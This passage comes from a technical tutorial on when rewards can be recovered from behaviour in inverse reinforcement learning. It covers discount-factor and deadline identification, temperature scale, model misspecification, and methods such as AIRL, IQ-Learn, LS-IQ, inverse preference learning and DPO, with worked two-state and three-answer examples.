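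Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents that share a reward but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities. The observer subtracts one agent's log-ratio identity from the other's, which eliminates the reward and leaves a linear equation for each state and action. The only unknowns are the two agents' values, so n states and k actions give nk equations in 2n unknowns. If solutions to these equations can differ only by constants, then at most one reward fits both agents, up to a constant.

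Two discount factors are enough for the two-state process. An agent with γ = 0 acts on immediate rewards alone, so in B it also chooses "go" with probability 0.64, and the calculation is the same as before. Two would not be enough if actions had no influence on the next state, because changing γ would then have no effect on behaviour, and the observer could compare rewards within a state but not between states. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors suffice in a classic family of control problems, in which the state moves linearly with the action and the reward is quadratic.

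They also ran a numerical test with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards. They first gave the algorithm the optimal policy for γ = 0.95. From six random starting points, it found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they also gave it the optimal policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant every time, with errors about a tenth as large.

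The test used exact policies and transition probabilities, which nobody has in practice. When these are estimated, the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on how different the two settings are. Agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94 behave almost identically, so small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues suggest checking for this sensitivity in advance using the singular values of the linear system.

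The assumption of a shared reward may be harder to satisfy, because two people who differ in patience may well differ in their tastes too. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to several experts, but they must still all be optimising the same reward. Watching one person before and after a change in their surroundings seems safer, provided the change doesn't alter what they want.

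### Agents with a deadline

A single agent in a single environment can provide the missing variation if it has a deadline. Suppose the two-state agent has two actions left and receives no reward afterwards. In B, it chooses "go" with probability 0.44 on the first action and 0.64 on the second. The second choice depends only on the immediate reward, while the first also takes into account which room the agent will be in for its last action. The log-odds of "go" rise by 0.83 between the two choices, and dividing by γ shows that, with one action left, being in B is worth 1.66 more than being in A. On the last action the reward is V(s) + log π(a|s), so the observer can again work out all four rewards up to a constant.

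This requires the rewards to stay the same as the deadline approaches. If they could change over time, the old ambiguity would return, with one free number for each state at each step before the end. The observer also needs to know what reward the agent gets for finishing in each state.

Kim and colleagues worked out when the method succeeds in deterministic environments. The observer can always learn which trajectories the agent prefers, and by how much, because for two trajectories with the same start, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is the difference between their total rewards (at β = 1). Dividing each total among its steps is harder, and is possible only if the agent can follow enough different paths.

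Kim and colleagues show that, if the agent can get from any state to any other, the division is possible for a long enough horizon exactly when the process is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A single action that leaves the agent where it is makes the process aperiodic. They therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences from its route through a maze to give the mouse the option of standing still.

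To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose both actions always take the agent to the other room. Adding c to both rewards in A and subtracting c/γ from both rewards in B can't affect the agent's choices, because it alternates between the rooms whatever it does. A starting state that the agent leaves and never returns to causes a similar problem, since one can add any constant to all the rewards there without changing the policy.

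Kim and colleagues did not settle the case of random environments. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments where, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent effects matches the number of states that could come next.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The ambiguity also shrinks if the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does there. Dvijotham and Todorov used this assumption for agents that choose the next state directly. For ordinary actions, any difference between two probabilities in the same state must then come from where the actions lead:

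β log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ( E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b] ).

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists if and only if some v satisfies this equation for every state and every pair of actions. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 and β = 1 moves to room B with probability 0.62 from either room. The log-odds are 0.5, so B's value is 1 higher than A's. The reward in B is also 1 higher, because expected future returns are the same from both rooms.

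In a deterministic environment, this reward is unique up to a constant if a chain of links connects every pair of states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, because its choice there depends on how their values compare. Without such chains, the states form separate groups, and the observer can't compare values across groups.

Most policies don't satisfy the equation for any v. If one does, that is some evidence for a state-only reward, but not proof, because the policy also fits every reward produced by shaping that reward, and most of those depend on the action.

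### The temperature as an unknown scale

All of these results assume that the observer knows the temperature β. Behaviour determines the reward only in units of β, so if β is unknown, the reward's scale is undetermined too.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the term "behavioural model" for a rule that turns rewards into policies. A behavioural model determines the reward "up to" a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same policy exactly when one of those transformations turns the first into the second. The policy of an entropy-regularised agent with a known temperature determines the reward r(s,a) up to potential shaping. If the temperature is unknown, the set also includes multiplication by a positive number.

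A second environment doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. If the observer of the locked door assumes β = 2, the gap between v(B) and v(A) comes out as 4 instead of 2, and all the differences between rewards double. These rewards still predict the agent's behaviour correctly in a third environment, provided that the observer keeps using β = 2. Similarly, Cao and colleagues note that Kareem Amin and colleagues, who studied agents without an entropy term, recover a state-only reward from several well-chosen environments only up to a scale and a constant.

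So the reward's scale hardly matters for forecasting one agent's choices. It does matter for comparing agents, because one who chooses more consistently than another may have stronger preferences or just a lower temperature. It also matters for converting the reward into other units, which is why Rust needed the price of an engine.

The inference goes wrong if the temperature changes between the two environments. Suppose being locked in makes the agent more erratic, raising β from 1 to 2. It then chooses "go" in B with probability 0.57 instead of 0.64. An observer who thinks β is still 1 will conclude that going is worth 0.30 more than staying, about half the true difference of 0.59.

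### When the behavioural model is wrong

Every policy that gives every action positive probability is optimal for some reward, so data from one environment can never show that the agent isn't optimising. The formula produces a reward whether the agent is rational or confused.

Data from two environments can expose the mistake. The Boltzmann-rational agent applies a softmax to the unregularised action-values. Locking the door lowers its probability of staying from 0.84 to 0.75 in A and from 0.53 to 0.36 in B. An observer who takes it for an entropy-regularised agent can fit a reward to either the open-door or the locked-door data, but no single reward fits both. The reward for staying in B exceeds the reward for staying in A by 0.25 in the open-door equations and by 0.57 in the locked-door equations, while the true difference is 0.71.

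Real people don't match any of the standard models exactly. Skalse and Abate find that the inferred reward is robust to some kinds of mismatch but highly sensitive to others. Even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function can cause a very large error in the reward.

The formula for the reward shows how this can happen. Let the agent's discount factor be γ and the observer's guess be γ′. The recovered reward contains the term v(s) − γ′E[v(s')], which is the same as

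v(s) − γE[v(s')] + (γ − γ′)E[v(s')].

The first two terms are harmless shaping. The last one rewards arriving in states with a high v, and v can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the observer of the two-state agent guesses γ = 0.49 instead of 0.5 and happens to choose v(A) = 0 and v(B) = −1000. The resulting reward fits the policy perfectly at γ = 0.49. At the true γ, it penalises the agent an extra 10 for every arrival in B, and an agent optimising it would leave B more than 99.9% of the time instead of 40%.

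Nobody would choose those values on purpose. If the observer anchors "stay" at zero instead, guessing a discount factor of 0.49 changes the recovered rewards by only about 0.01. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to a careful analysis of an impatient agent. The problem is more serious for patient agents. At γ = 0.99, the value of a state can be a hundred times the reward for a single step, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can distort the recovered reward by as much as the full reward for one step.

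There may be no correct discount factor to find. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit of 30 arrives a step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

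Only exponential discounting rules out preference reversals over time. Skalse and Abate prove that under any other kind of discounting, the reward generally can't be inferred from behaviour precisely enough to identify the correct optimal policy. This ambiguity is worse than that of an entropy-regularised agent, where all the rewards consistent with its behaviour have the same optimal policy as long as the environment stays the same.

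In experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, more accurate models of behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. But it is difficult to learn the behavioural model and the reward together from the same data. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a learner that favours the simplest joint explanation will always face degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but imply the wrong preferences.

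## Learning policy and reward together: AIRL and IQ-Learn (2017–2023)

The inversions so far start from a table of action probabilities and known transition probabilities, but someone who wants a robot to learn from an expert usually has neither. The states are continuous, so the expert may never visit the same one twice, and only some recorded demonstrations and perhaps a simulator are available. Since 2017, researchers have handled such problems by training neural networks that represent the policy and the reward together.

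### A discriminator with the policy inside it

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted an idea from image generation. One network produces imitations, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them from the real thing. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the real samples are the expert's actions and the imitations come from a policy π that is still learning. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

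D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / ( exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) ),

where f is a learned score and the temperature β is 1. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D is high on the expert's actions and low on the learner's.
3. Improve the policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

Substituting the formula for D into this reward gives f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is its entropy, so the third step is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

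If training succeeds, the learner acts exactly like the expert, and the best discriminator does no better than chance. D is then 1/2 everywhere, so exp(f) = π and f = log π, which is the soft advantage. This is the log-probability reward again, and Kang observes that it contains no information beyond the choice probabilities that Hotz and Miller started from.

Putting π inside the discriminator still helps recover a reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method, uses an unrestricted discriminator, whose output is 1/2 everywhere when imitation is perfect and so contains no reward.

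### Separating reward from potential

To get from the soft advantage to a reward, Fu and colleagues gave the score a fixed form:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

They intend g to be the reward and h to absorb any shaping. In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so g = r and h = V is one solution. Kang shows when it is essentially the only one. Let Δ be the error in h and δ the error in g. Since both versions give the same score on every transition,

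δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0.

If the agent can reach either of two states from the same s, Δ must be equal at both. When chains of such links connect all the states, Δ is a constant c everywhere and δ is (1 − γ)c, so the reward is correct up to a constant.

For the earlier agent that moves to room B with probability 0.62 from either room, g and h both come out 1 higher in B, matching the true differences in reward and value.

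The result fails without its assumptions. If g can depend on the action, any h works, because g can be any of the rewards that fit the policy. If g depends only on the state but the true reward also depends on the action, the score can't match the expert. For the original two-state agent, the choices in A require h(B) − h(A) = −2.77, but those in B require +0.81. Random environments cause another problem, because log π doesn't depend on which state the agent lands in, whereas γh(s') does. Even if the two agree on average, recovering the reward requires the actions to have sufficiently varied effects.

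Fu and colleagues tested the separation by changing the environment after learning the reward. In small random processes with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities. The version with action-dependent rewards recovered the advantage, and its policy was only slightly better than random after the change.

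In a harder test, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl with its hind legs, so the reward had captured the goal of moving forwards. The agent scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned on the intact ant.

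Restricting the reward to states can also hurt imitation when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert.

### The inverse soft Bellman operator

AIRL needs new samples from the environment after every change to the policy, and like other adversarial methods it can fail to converge. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided the contest between two networks by learning only Q. The softmax of Q is a policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives a reward. For any policy π, the rearrangement is

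(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')], where V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s)[ Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s) ].

The map T^π is the inverse soft Bellman operator. Garg and colleagues set β to 1, while *RIZE* (2025), a later variant with adaptive regularisation, writes the temperature explicitly.

For a fixed policy, the operator is one-to-one: each Q gives one reward, and each reward comes from exactly one Q. To prove this, write Q, r and log π as lists with one entry for each state and action. Let P^π be the matrix that averages a list over the next state and the policy's next action. The definition becomes

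r = Q − γP^π(Q − β log π),

and subtracting β log π from both sides gives

r − β log π = (I − γP^π)(Q − β log π).

If two Q functions gave the same reward, their difference d would satisfy d = γP^π d. Each entry of P^π d is an average of entries of d, so the largest entry of d in absolute size would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero. A Q also exists for every reward, because I − γP^π has the inverse I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, and this series converges. With x = r − β log π, the solution is

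Q = β log π + x + γP^π x + γ²(P^π)² x + …

Garg and colleagues prove a second version in which the policy changes with Q. If π is always the softmax of Q, then V^π is the log-sum-exp of Q. The map from Q to reward is still one-to-one because the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution for each reward. Applying the map to the two-state agent's Q-values gives its true rewards.

Although rewards and Q functions correspond one-to-one, many rewards still produce the same policy. For example, subtracting 2 from both Q-values in B doesn't change the policy, but the map then returns the log-probability reward.

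### From a two-player game to one function

IQ-Learn starts from the same kind of game as the adversarial methods. One player picks a reward under which the expert does much better than the learner, and the other picks the learner's policy:

max over r, min over π of E_E[r] − E_π[r] − βH(π) − ψ(r).

Here E_E and E_π average over the discounted visits of the expert and the learner, with weights that add up to 1. H(π) is the learner's average entropy, and ψ is a penalty that stops the rewards from growing without limit. Three steps reduce the game to a single maximisation.

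First, replace r with T^π Q. Nothing is lost, because the operator is one-to-one.

Second, simplify the learner's part. The reward and entropy bonus that a policy collects add up to its soft value at the starting state, so E_π[T^π Q] + βH(π) = (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)]. Suppose the penalty is an average over the expert's visits, and let φ(x) be x minus the penalty on a reward of x. The objective is now

E_E[ φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')]) ] − (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)].

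The third step is to solve for the policy. As long as φ is increasing, the objective falls as V^π rises, so the learner minimises it by making V^π as high as possible in every state. From the one-state problem, V^π(s) equals the log-sum-exp of Q, minus β times the KL divergence from π to the softmax of Q. The best policy is therefore the softmax, which makes the KL term zero and V^π equal to the log-sum-exp V.

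The objective now depends only on Q, and it is concave in Q because log-sum-exp is convex and appears only with a minus sign, and applying an increasing concave φ preserves concavity. Gradient ascent on a table of Q-values therefore can't get stuck at a poor local maximum. This guarantee doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network, since Q is not a linear function of them.

### The chi-squared objective and the algorithm

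The main version of IQ-Learn penalises squared rewards, with φ(x) = x − x²/(4α). Writing r_Q(s,a) for Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], the objective to maximise is

**J(Q) = E_E[ r_Q(s,a) − r_Q(s,a)²/(4α) ] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].**

With this penalty, the game is equivalent to minimising the chi-squared divergence between the learner's and the expert's visits, minus an entropy bonus. This φ increases only up to x = 2α, but Garg and colleagues prove that the game still has exactly one solution and that its rewards lie in the range where φ isn't decreasing.

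The algorithm is a small change to existing Q-learning code, fewer than 15 lines:

1. Sample transitions (s, a, s') from the demonstrations. In the online version, half of each batch comes from the learner's own experience.
2. Compute V(s) and V(s') from the Q network by log-sum-exp.
3. Change the network's weights to increase J. The average of V(s) − γV(s') over the sampled transitions replaces (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]. The two are equal in expectation, and using starting states alone led to overfitting.
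4. If actions are continuous, log-sum-exp is too hard to compute, so train a separate policy network towards the softmax of Q and use its V^π instead.

After training, the reward for a transition is r = Q(s,a) − γV(s'). Averaging it over next states gives r_Q(s,a). But when transitions are random, squaring the reward computed from a single sampled next state biases the penalty.

### Imitation from one demonstration

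IQ-Learn imitated very well by the standards of 2021. The table shows scores on simulated robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, after training on one demonstration. ValueDICE, an earlier method, also learns a value function but trains it adversarially.

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
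| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The experts in these tasks were agents trained with an entropy bonus, so they matched IQ-Learn's assumptions. The Atari experts were ordinary Q-learning agents. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 807 on Space Invaders against the expert's 823, and 19 on Pong against 21, but only 3,025 on BeamRider against 4,295.

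A toy problem shows why IQ-Learn can beat behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions. The first action leads at random to one of two states, and the single demonstration reaches only one of them. Cloning learns nothing about what to do in the other state, and it scored 54 out of 100. IQ-Learn could practise in the environment, so it found the action that leads from that state back to the demonstrated path and scored 100.

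### The level that only the penalty chooses

Good imitation doesn't show that the recovered reward is right. Kang separates the two questions by rewriting the objective. Over the expert's own visits, the average of V(s) − γV(s') equals (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]. Substituting this into J gives

J(Q) = E_E[ Q(s,a) − V(s) ] − E_E[ r_Q(s,a)² ]/(4α).

For the softmax policy, Q(s,a) − V(s) equals β log π(a|s), so the first term is β times the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions, the quantity that behavioural cloning maximises. Garg and colleagues derive an objective of this form for when the learner can't interact with the environment.

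Adding any function c(s) to all the Q-values in each state also adds c(s) to V(s), so the likelihood doesn't change. The reward changes by c(s) − γE[c(s')], which is potential shaping. The policy doesn't depend on the overall level of Q in each state, so the likelihood can't determine that level. Only the penalty can, by favouring rewards with a small average square.

In the two-state process, suppose there are unlimited demonstrations and the penalty is so weak that the learned policy is almost exactly the expert's. Of all the rewards that fit this policy, IQ-Learn then selects the one with the smallest average square over the expert's visits. This reward depends on where the demonstrations start, even if the expert's policy stays the same.

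| | True reward | Demonstrations start in A | Demonstrations start in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| A, go | −2.61 | −0.75 | −1.18 |
| B, stay | 0.49 | −0.33 | 0.12 |
| B, go | 1.08 | −1.07 | −0.19 |
| Probability of "go" with B locked | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Both recovered rewards make leaving B look worse than staying, when leaving is actually better. Starting in A gives more weight to the transitions out of A, so the penalty shrinks the rewards there more.

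A formula in the paper's appendix gives the reward at the optimum as 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E), where ρ and ρ_E are how often the learner and the expert take a given action in a given state. If the learner copied the expert perfectly, the reward would be zero everywhere, and a learner with an entropy bonus and no reward would act at random. The learned policy therefore has to differ slightly from the expert's, and the reward is a magnified measure of that difference.

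Garg and colleagues prove that their problem has a unique solution. This is consistent with Kang's analysis, because the problem includes the penalty, and a different penalty would give a different unique solution. Kang says that the penalty selects one reward but does not identify the true one, which seems right. An analyst can at least defend an anchor action from outside knowledge, but it is hard to see what knowledge of the expert would support the claim that its rewards have the smallest average square. Garg and colleagues also caution that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be transferred to a new environment.

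Without the penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is flat along every shift c(s), so it doesn't determine the level and has infinitely many solutions. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, write the objective without the penalty and incorrectly say that its convexity guarantees a unique solution.

The IQ-Learn paper evaluates its recovered rewards mainly by their correlation with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 on Hopper (with 10 demonstrations) and on the pole-balancing task CartPole, but 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. The Hopper figure compares total rewards over whole episodes, so it is a weak test of the rewards' level. Shaping terms cancel in a discounted total except at the first and last states, so a badly shaped reward could score almost as well as the true one. GAIL scored 0.90 on the same test, even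 though its ideal discriminator contains no reward. Comparing rewards for single steps, or behaviour in a changed environment, would have been more informative.

### Repairs to the penalty

For continuous control, Garg and colleagues found training more stable when they also penalised rewards on the learner's own transitions. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this change does. With equal weight on both sources and a penalty of strength c, the optimal reward becomes

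r = (1/c) × (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. The original formula has no lower limit, since ρ/ρ_E can be enormous where the expert rarely goes. They also show that fitting Q now amounts to a least-squares problem, in which the target reward is 1/c for the expert's transitions and −1/c for the learner's. The programmer's choice of c therefore sets the scale of the rewards and of Q.

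The change also breaks a step in IQ-Learn's derivation, because the softmax of Q is no longer the learner's optimal policy once the penalty depends on the learner's behaviour. LS-IQ trains an additional network to correct for this. It also corrects how states that end an episode are handled, because implicitly giving them a reward of zero can teach the learner to seek or avoid them without good reason. Al-Hafez and colleagues report that LS-IQ outperforms earlier methods, particularly on tasks with such states.

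These changes fix problems with imitation, but they don't identify the expert's reward. The reward is still zero under the new formula wherever the learner matches the expert.

### Starting from a cloned policy

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) first clones the expert's policy, then uses β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, where π_ref is uniform. The cloned policy is optimal for this reward by construction, a property the paper calls coherence. This avoids training the policy and reward against each other. It also fixes the reward's level explicitly by setting every state's soft value to zero.

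The method then uses this reward to improve the policy through further practice. The policy is already optimal for this reward, so it couldn't improve if the temperature and reference stayed the same. If the clone is accurate, though, the log-ratio is a shaped version of the expert's true reward, and shaping preserves the optimal policy at every temperature. Training on this reward at a lower temperature would therefore produce the policy the expert would follow if it chose less randomly. In the two-state process, such an agent would nearly always stay in its current state, as it would under the true reward.

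*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tuning large imitation-trained policies and relies on the same shaping argument. The argument holds only if the clone is accurate in every state the agent might reach and the environment's dynamics stay the same. During practice, the agent is likely to reach some states far from the demonstrations, where the log-ratio depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

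### Learning Q from comparisons

Inverse preference learning, which Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh introduced in 2023, applies the inverse soft Bellman operator to people's preferences between pairs of short behaviour segments. The usual approach fits a reward model to these preferences and then trains a policy on it. Hejna and Sadigh instead write each segment's total reward in terms of Q, and adjust Q until the preferred segments tend to have the higher totals. As in IQ-Learn, the softmax of Q is the policy, and a penalty keeps the implied rewards small.

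Comparisons can provide information about the level of each state that demonstrations can't. Suppose someone compares one step of staying in A with one step of staying in B. If their judgements follow the true rewards, the odds that they prefer B depend on the reward difference of 0.71. Shaping changes this difference, so it would also change the odds. The comparison doesn't provide this information if both segments have the same start state, end state and number of steps, because shaping then adds the same amount to both discounted totals.

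## Direct preference optimisation as a one-step inversion (2023)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) appeared in the same year as inverse preference learning and also learns a policy from comparisons, but it treats a language model's whole answer as a single action. The state is the prompt x, the action is the complete answer y, and nothing comes afterwards. With no next state, the soft Bellman equation reduces to Q(x,y) = r(x,y), and the optimal policy is

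π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

**r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).**

This is the log-ratio identity with V(x) = β log Z(x). The first term is easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to any answer. But Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 words, which is far too many to sum over.

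### Why the unknown term cancels

Rafailov and colleagues wanted a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model on people's preferences. RLHF starts from a model trained to imitate good answers, called π_ref. This model produces two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then trains the language model to maximise the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref.

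The reward model needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of the time. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Reverse KL* that people would choose this way if an independent Gumbel shock were added to each reward, as in Rust's model of Harold Zurcher.

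Only the difference between two rewards matters in this model, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Let y_w be the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The negative log-likelihood of the choices is the DPO loss:

**L(π) = −E log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).**

The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward network's output. Zurcher's observer started with a policy and looked for the reward that explained it, whereas the trainer in DPO adjusts the policy until the reward it would be optimal for fits the comparisons.

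Each training step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight equal to the probability, under the implicit reward, that y_l is preferred to y_w. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when π = π_ref. It falls to 0.12 when the implicit reward of y_w is 2 higher than that of y_l, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

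The temperature is less of a problem here than it was for Zurcher. The comparisons determine the reward in units of the annotators' noise, and the trainer chooses β. If the policy can take any form, halving β doubles the log-ratios and leaves the fitted reward differences unchanged. Anyone who knows the β used in training can therefore recover the reward's scale.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. In summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a film-review task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to that reward. The two methods have the same objective, so DPO must have optimised it better. These experiments tested the policy, and researchers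 later examined how well the implicit reward judges new answers.

### One reward from each class

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons, because f(x) cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) is potential shaping in a one-step process.

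Rafailov et al. then prove that DPO loses no generality by writing the reward as a log-ratio. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r gives an equivalent reward, because Z depends only on the prompt x. By the inversion formula, this new reward equals β log(π*/π_ref). Every equivalence class therefore contains a reward of this form, provided that π_ref gives every answer a positive probability.

Each class contains only one such reward, because the probabilities π(y|x) must add up to 1:

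Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1.

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the left side of the equation by exp(f(x)/β), so the equation still holds only if f(x) = 0. The equation sets the soft value of every prompt to zero. The log-probability reward likewise sets the soft value of every state to zero, but with an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy.

This choice is less risky for whole answers than it was for the two-room agent. An answer leads to no later state, so a change like locking a door can't alter its consequences. The implicit reward therefore gives the right differences between answers to the same prompt, even if some of them become unavailable. It can't compare answers to different prompts. If all the answers to one prompt are equally bad and all the answers to another are equally good, they all have an implicit reward of zero. The ambiguity about later states returns when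 we try to find the reward of each word within an answer.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β = 1. The reference model gives the answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Answer | Reference | Trained model | Implicit reward, log(π/π_ref) | Log-probability, log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.69 |
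| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −1.20 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.69 | −1.61 |

The third answer has the highest reward, even though the trained model is least likely to give it. Training doubled its probability and reduced that of the first answer. The model is still more likely to give the first answer because it had a strong tendency to do so before training, and the KL penalty discourages moving away from that tendency. According to the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would choose the third answer over the first 71% of the time.

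At a lower temperature, the same reward would outweigh the reference policy. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives the third answer with probability 0.73 and the first with probability 0.13.

The last column shows the reward, up to a constant, that an observer would infer by assuming a uniform reference. This reward reverses the ranking. The observer can't tell which column is right from the trained model's probabilities alone, and so has to know the reference.

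### Other penalties, other formulas

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, replace the KL penalty with any strongly convex function Ω of the action probabilities. Strong convexity guarantees exactly one optimal policy. The soft value becomes the maximum of Σ p(a)Q(s,a) − Ω(p) over action distributions p, which is log-sum-exp when Ω is β times the negative entropy.

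If the optimal policy uses every action, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the objective. The difference between an action's Q-value and the derivative of the penalty Ω with respect to that action's probability must therefore be the same for all actions in a state. So this derivative replaces the log-ratio in the inversion, which again leaves an unknown constant in each state.

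Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constant to give a closed formula. Writing Ω′(s,a) for the derivative, their reward is

t(s,a) = Ω′(s,a) − Σ π(b|s) Ω′(s,b) + Ω(π(·|s)).

The reward's average over the policy's own actions is Ω(π), which the agent's penalty cancels exactly, so every state has a value of zero. With an entropy bonus, the formula gives β log π(a|s). Jeon and colleagues prove that the policy is the unique optimum for this reward and that shaping produces further solutions, but leave open whether any others exist.

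If the policy gives every action positive probability and the penalty is differentiable, potential shaping produces every reward that fits the policy. The Q-values of any two such rewards differ by a term c(s) that depends only on the state, because the penalty's derivatives at the policy are the same for both. Geist and colleagues show that adding a constant to every Q-value in a state adds the same constant to the state's value, so the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, as they did with an entropy bonus.

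The inversion recovers less information if the policy gives some actions zero probability. One penalty that can give such a policy is the negative Tsallis entropy, (β/2)(Σ p(a)² − 1). With two actions, the difference between their probabilities is the difference between their Q-values divided by β, until the Q-values are β apart. Beyond that point, the agent never takes the worse action, and the observer learns only that it is worse by at least β.

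Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to DPO. They consider f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio u = π/π_ref over the reference's answers. The KL penalty is the case f(u) = u log u. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(x,y) = β f′( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x) − α(y).

λ(x) comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, and α(y) from the requirement that none is negative. λ(x) cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, as Z(x) did. α(y) would not cancel, but it is zero for any answer with positive probability. If f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches 0, every answer keeps positive probability, so α(y) is always zero.

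The table applies some of these formulas to the three answers, with β = 1 and the second answer's reward set to zero. Forward KL is the divergence with the two policies swapped, and Jensen–Shannon is a symmetric variant of KL.

| Penalty | f′(u), up to a constant | First | Second | Third | Predicted preference for third over first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | log u | −0.18 | 0 | 0.69 | 71% |
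| Forward KL | −1/u | −0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −0.10 | 0 | 0.29 | 59% |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | −0.33 | 0 | 2.00 | 91% |

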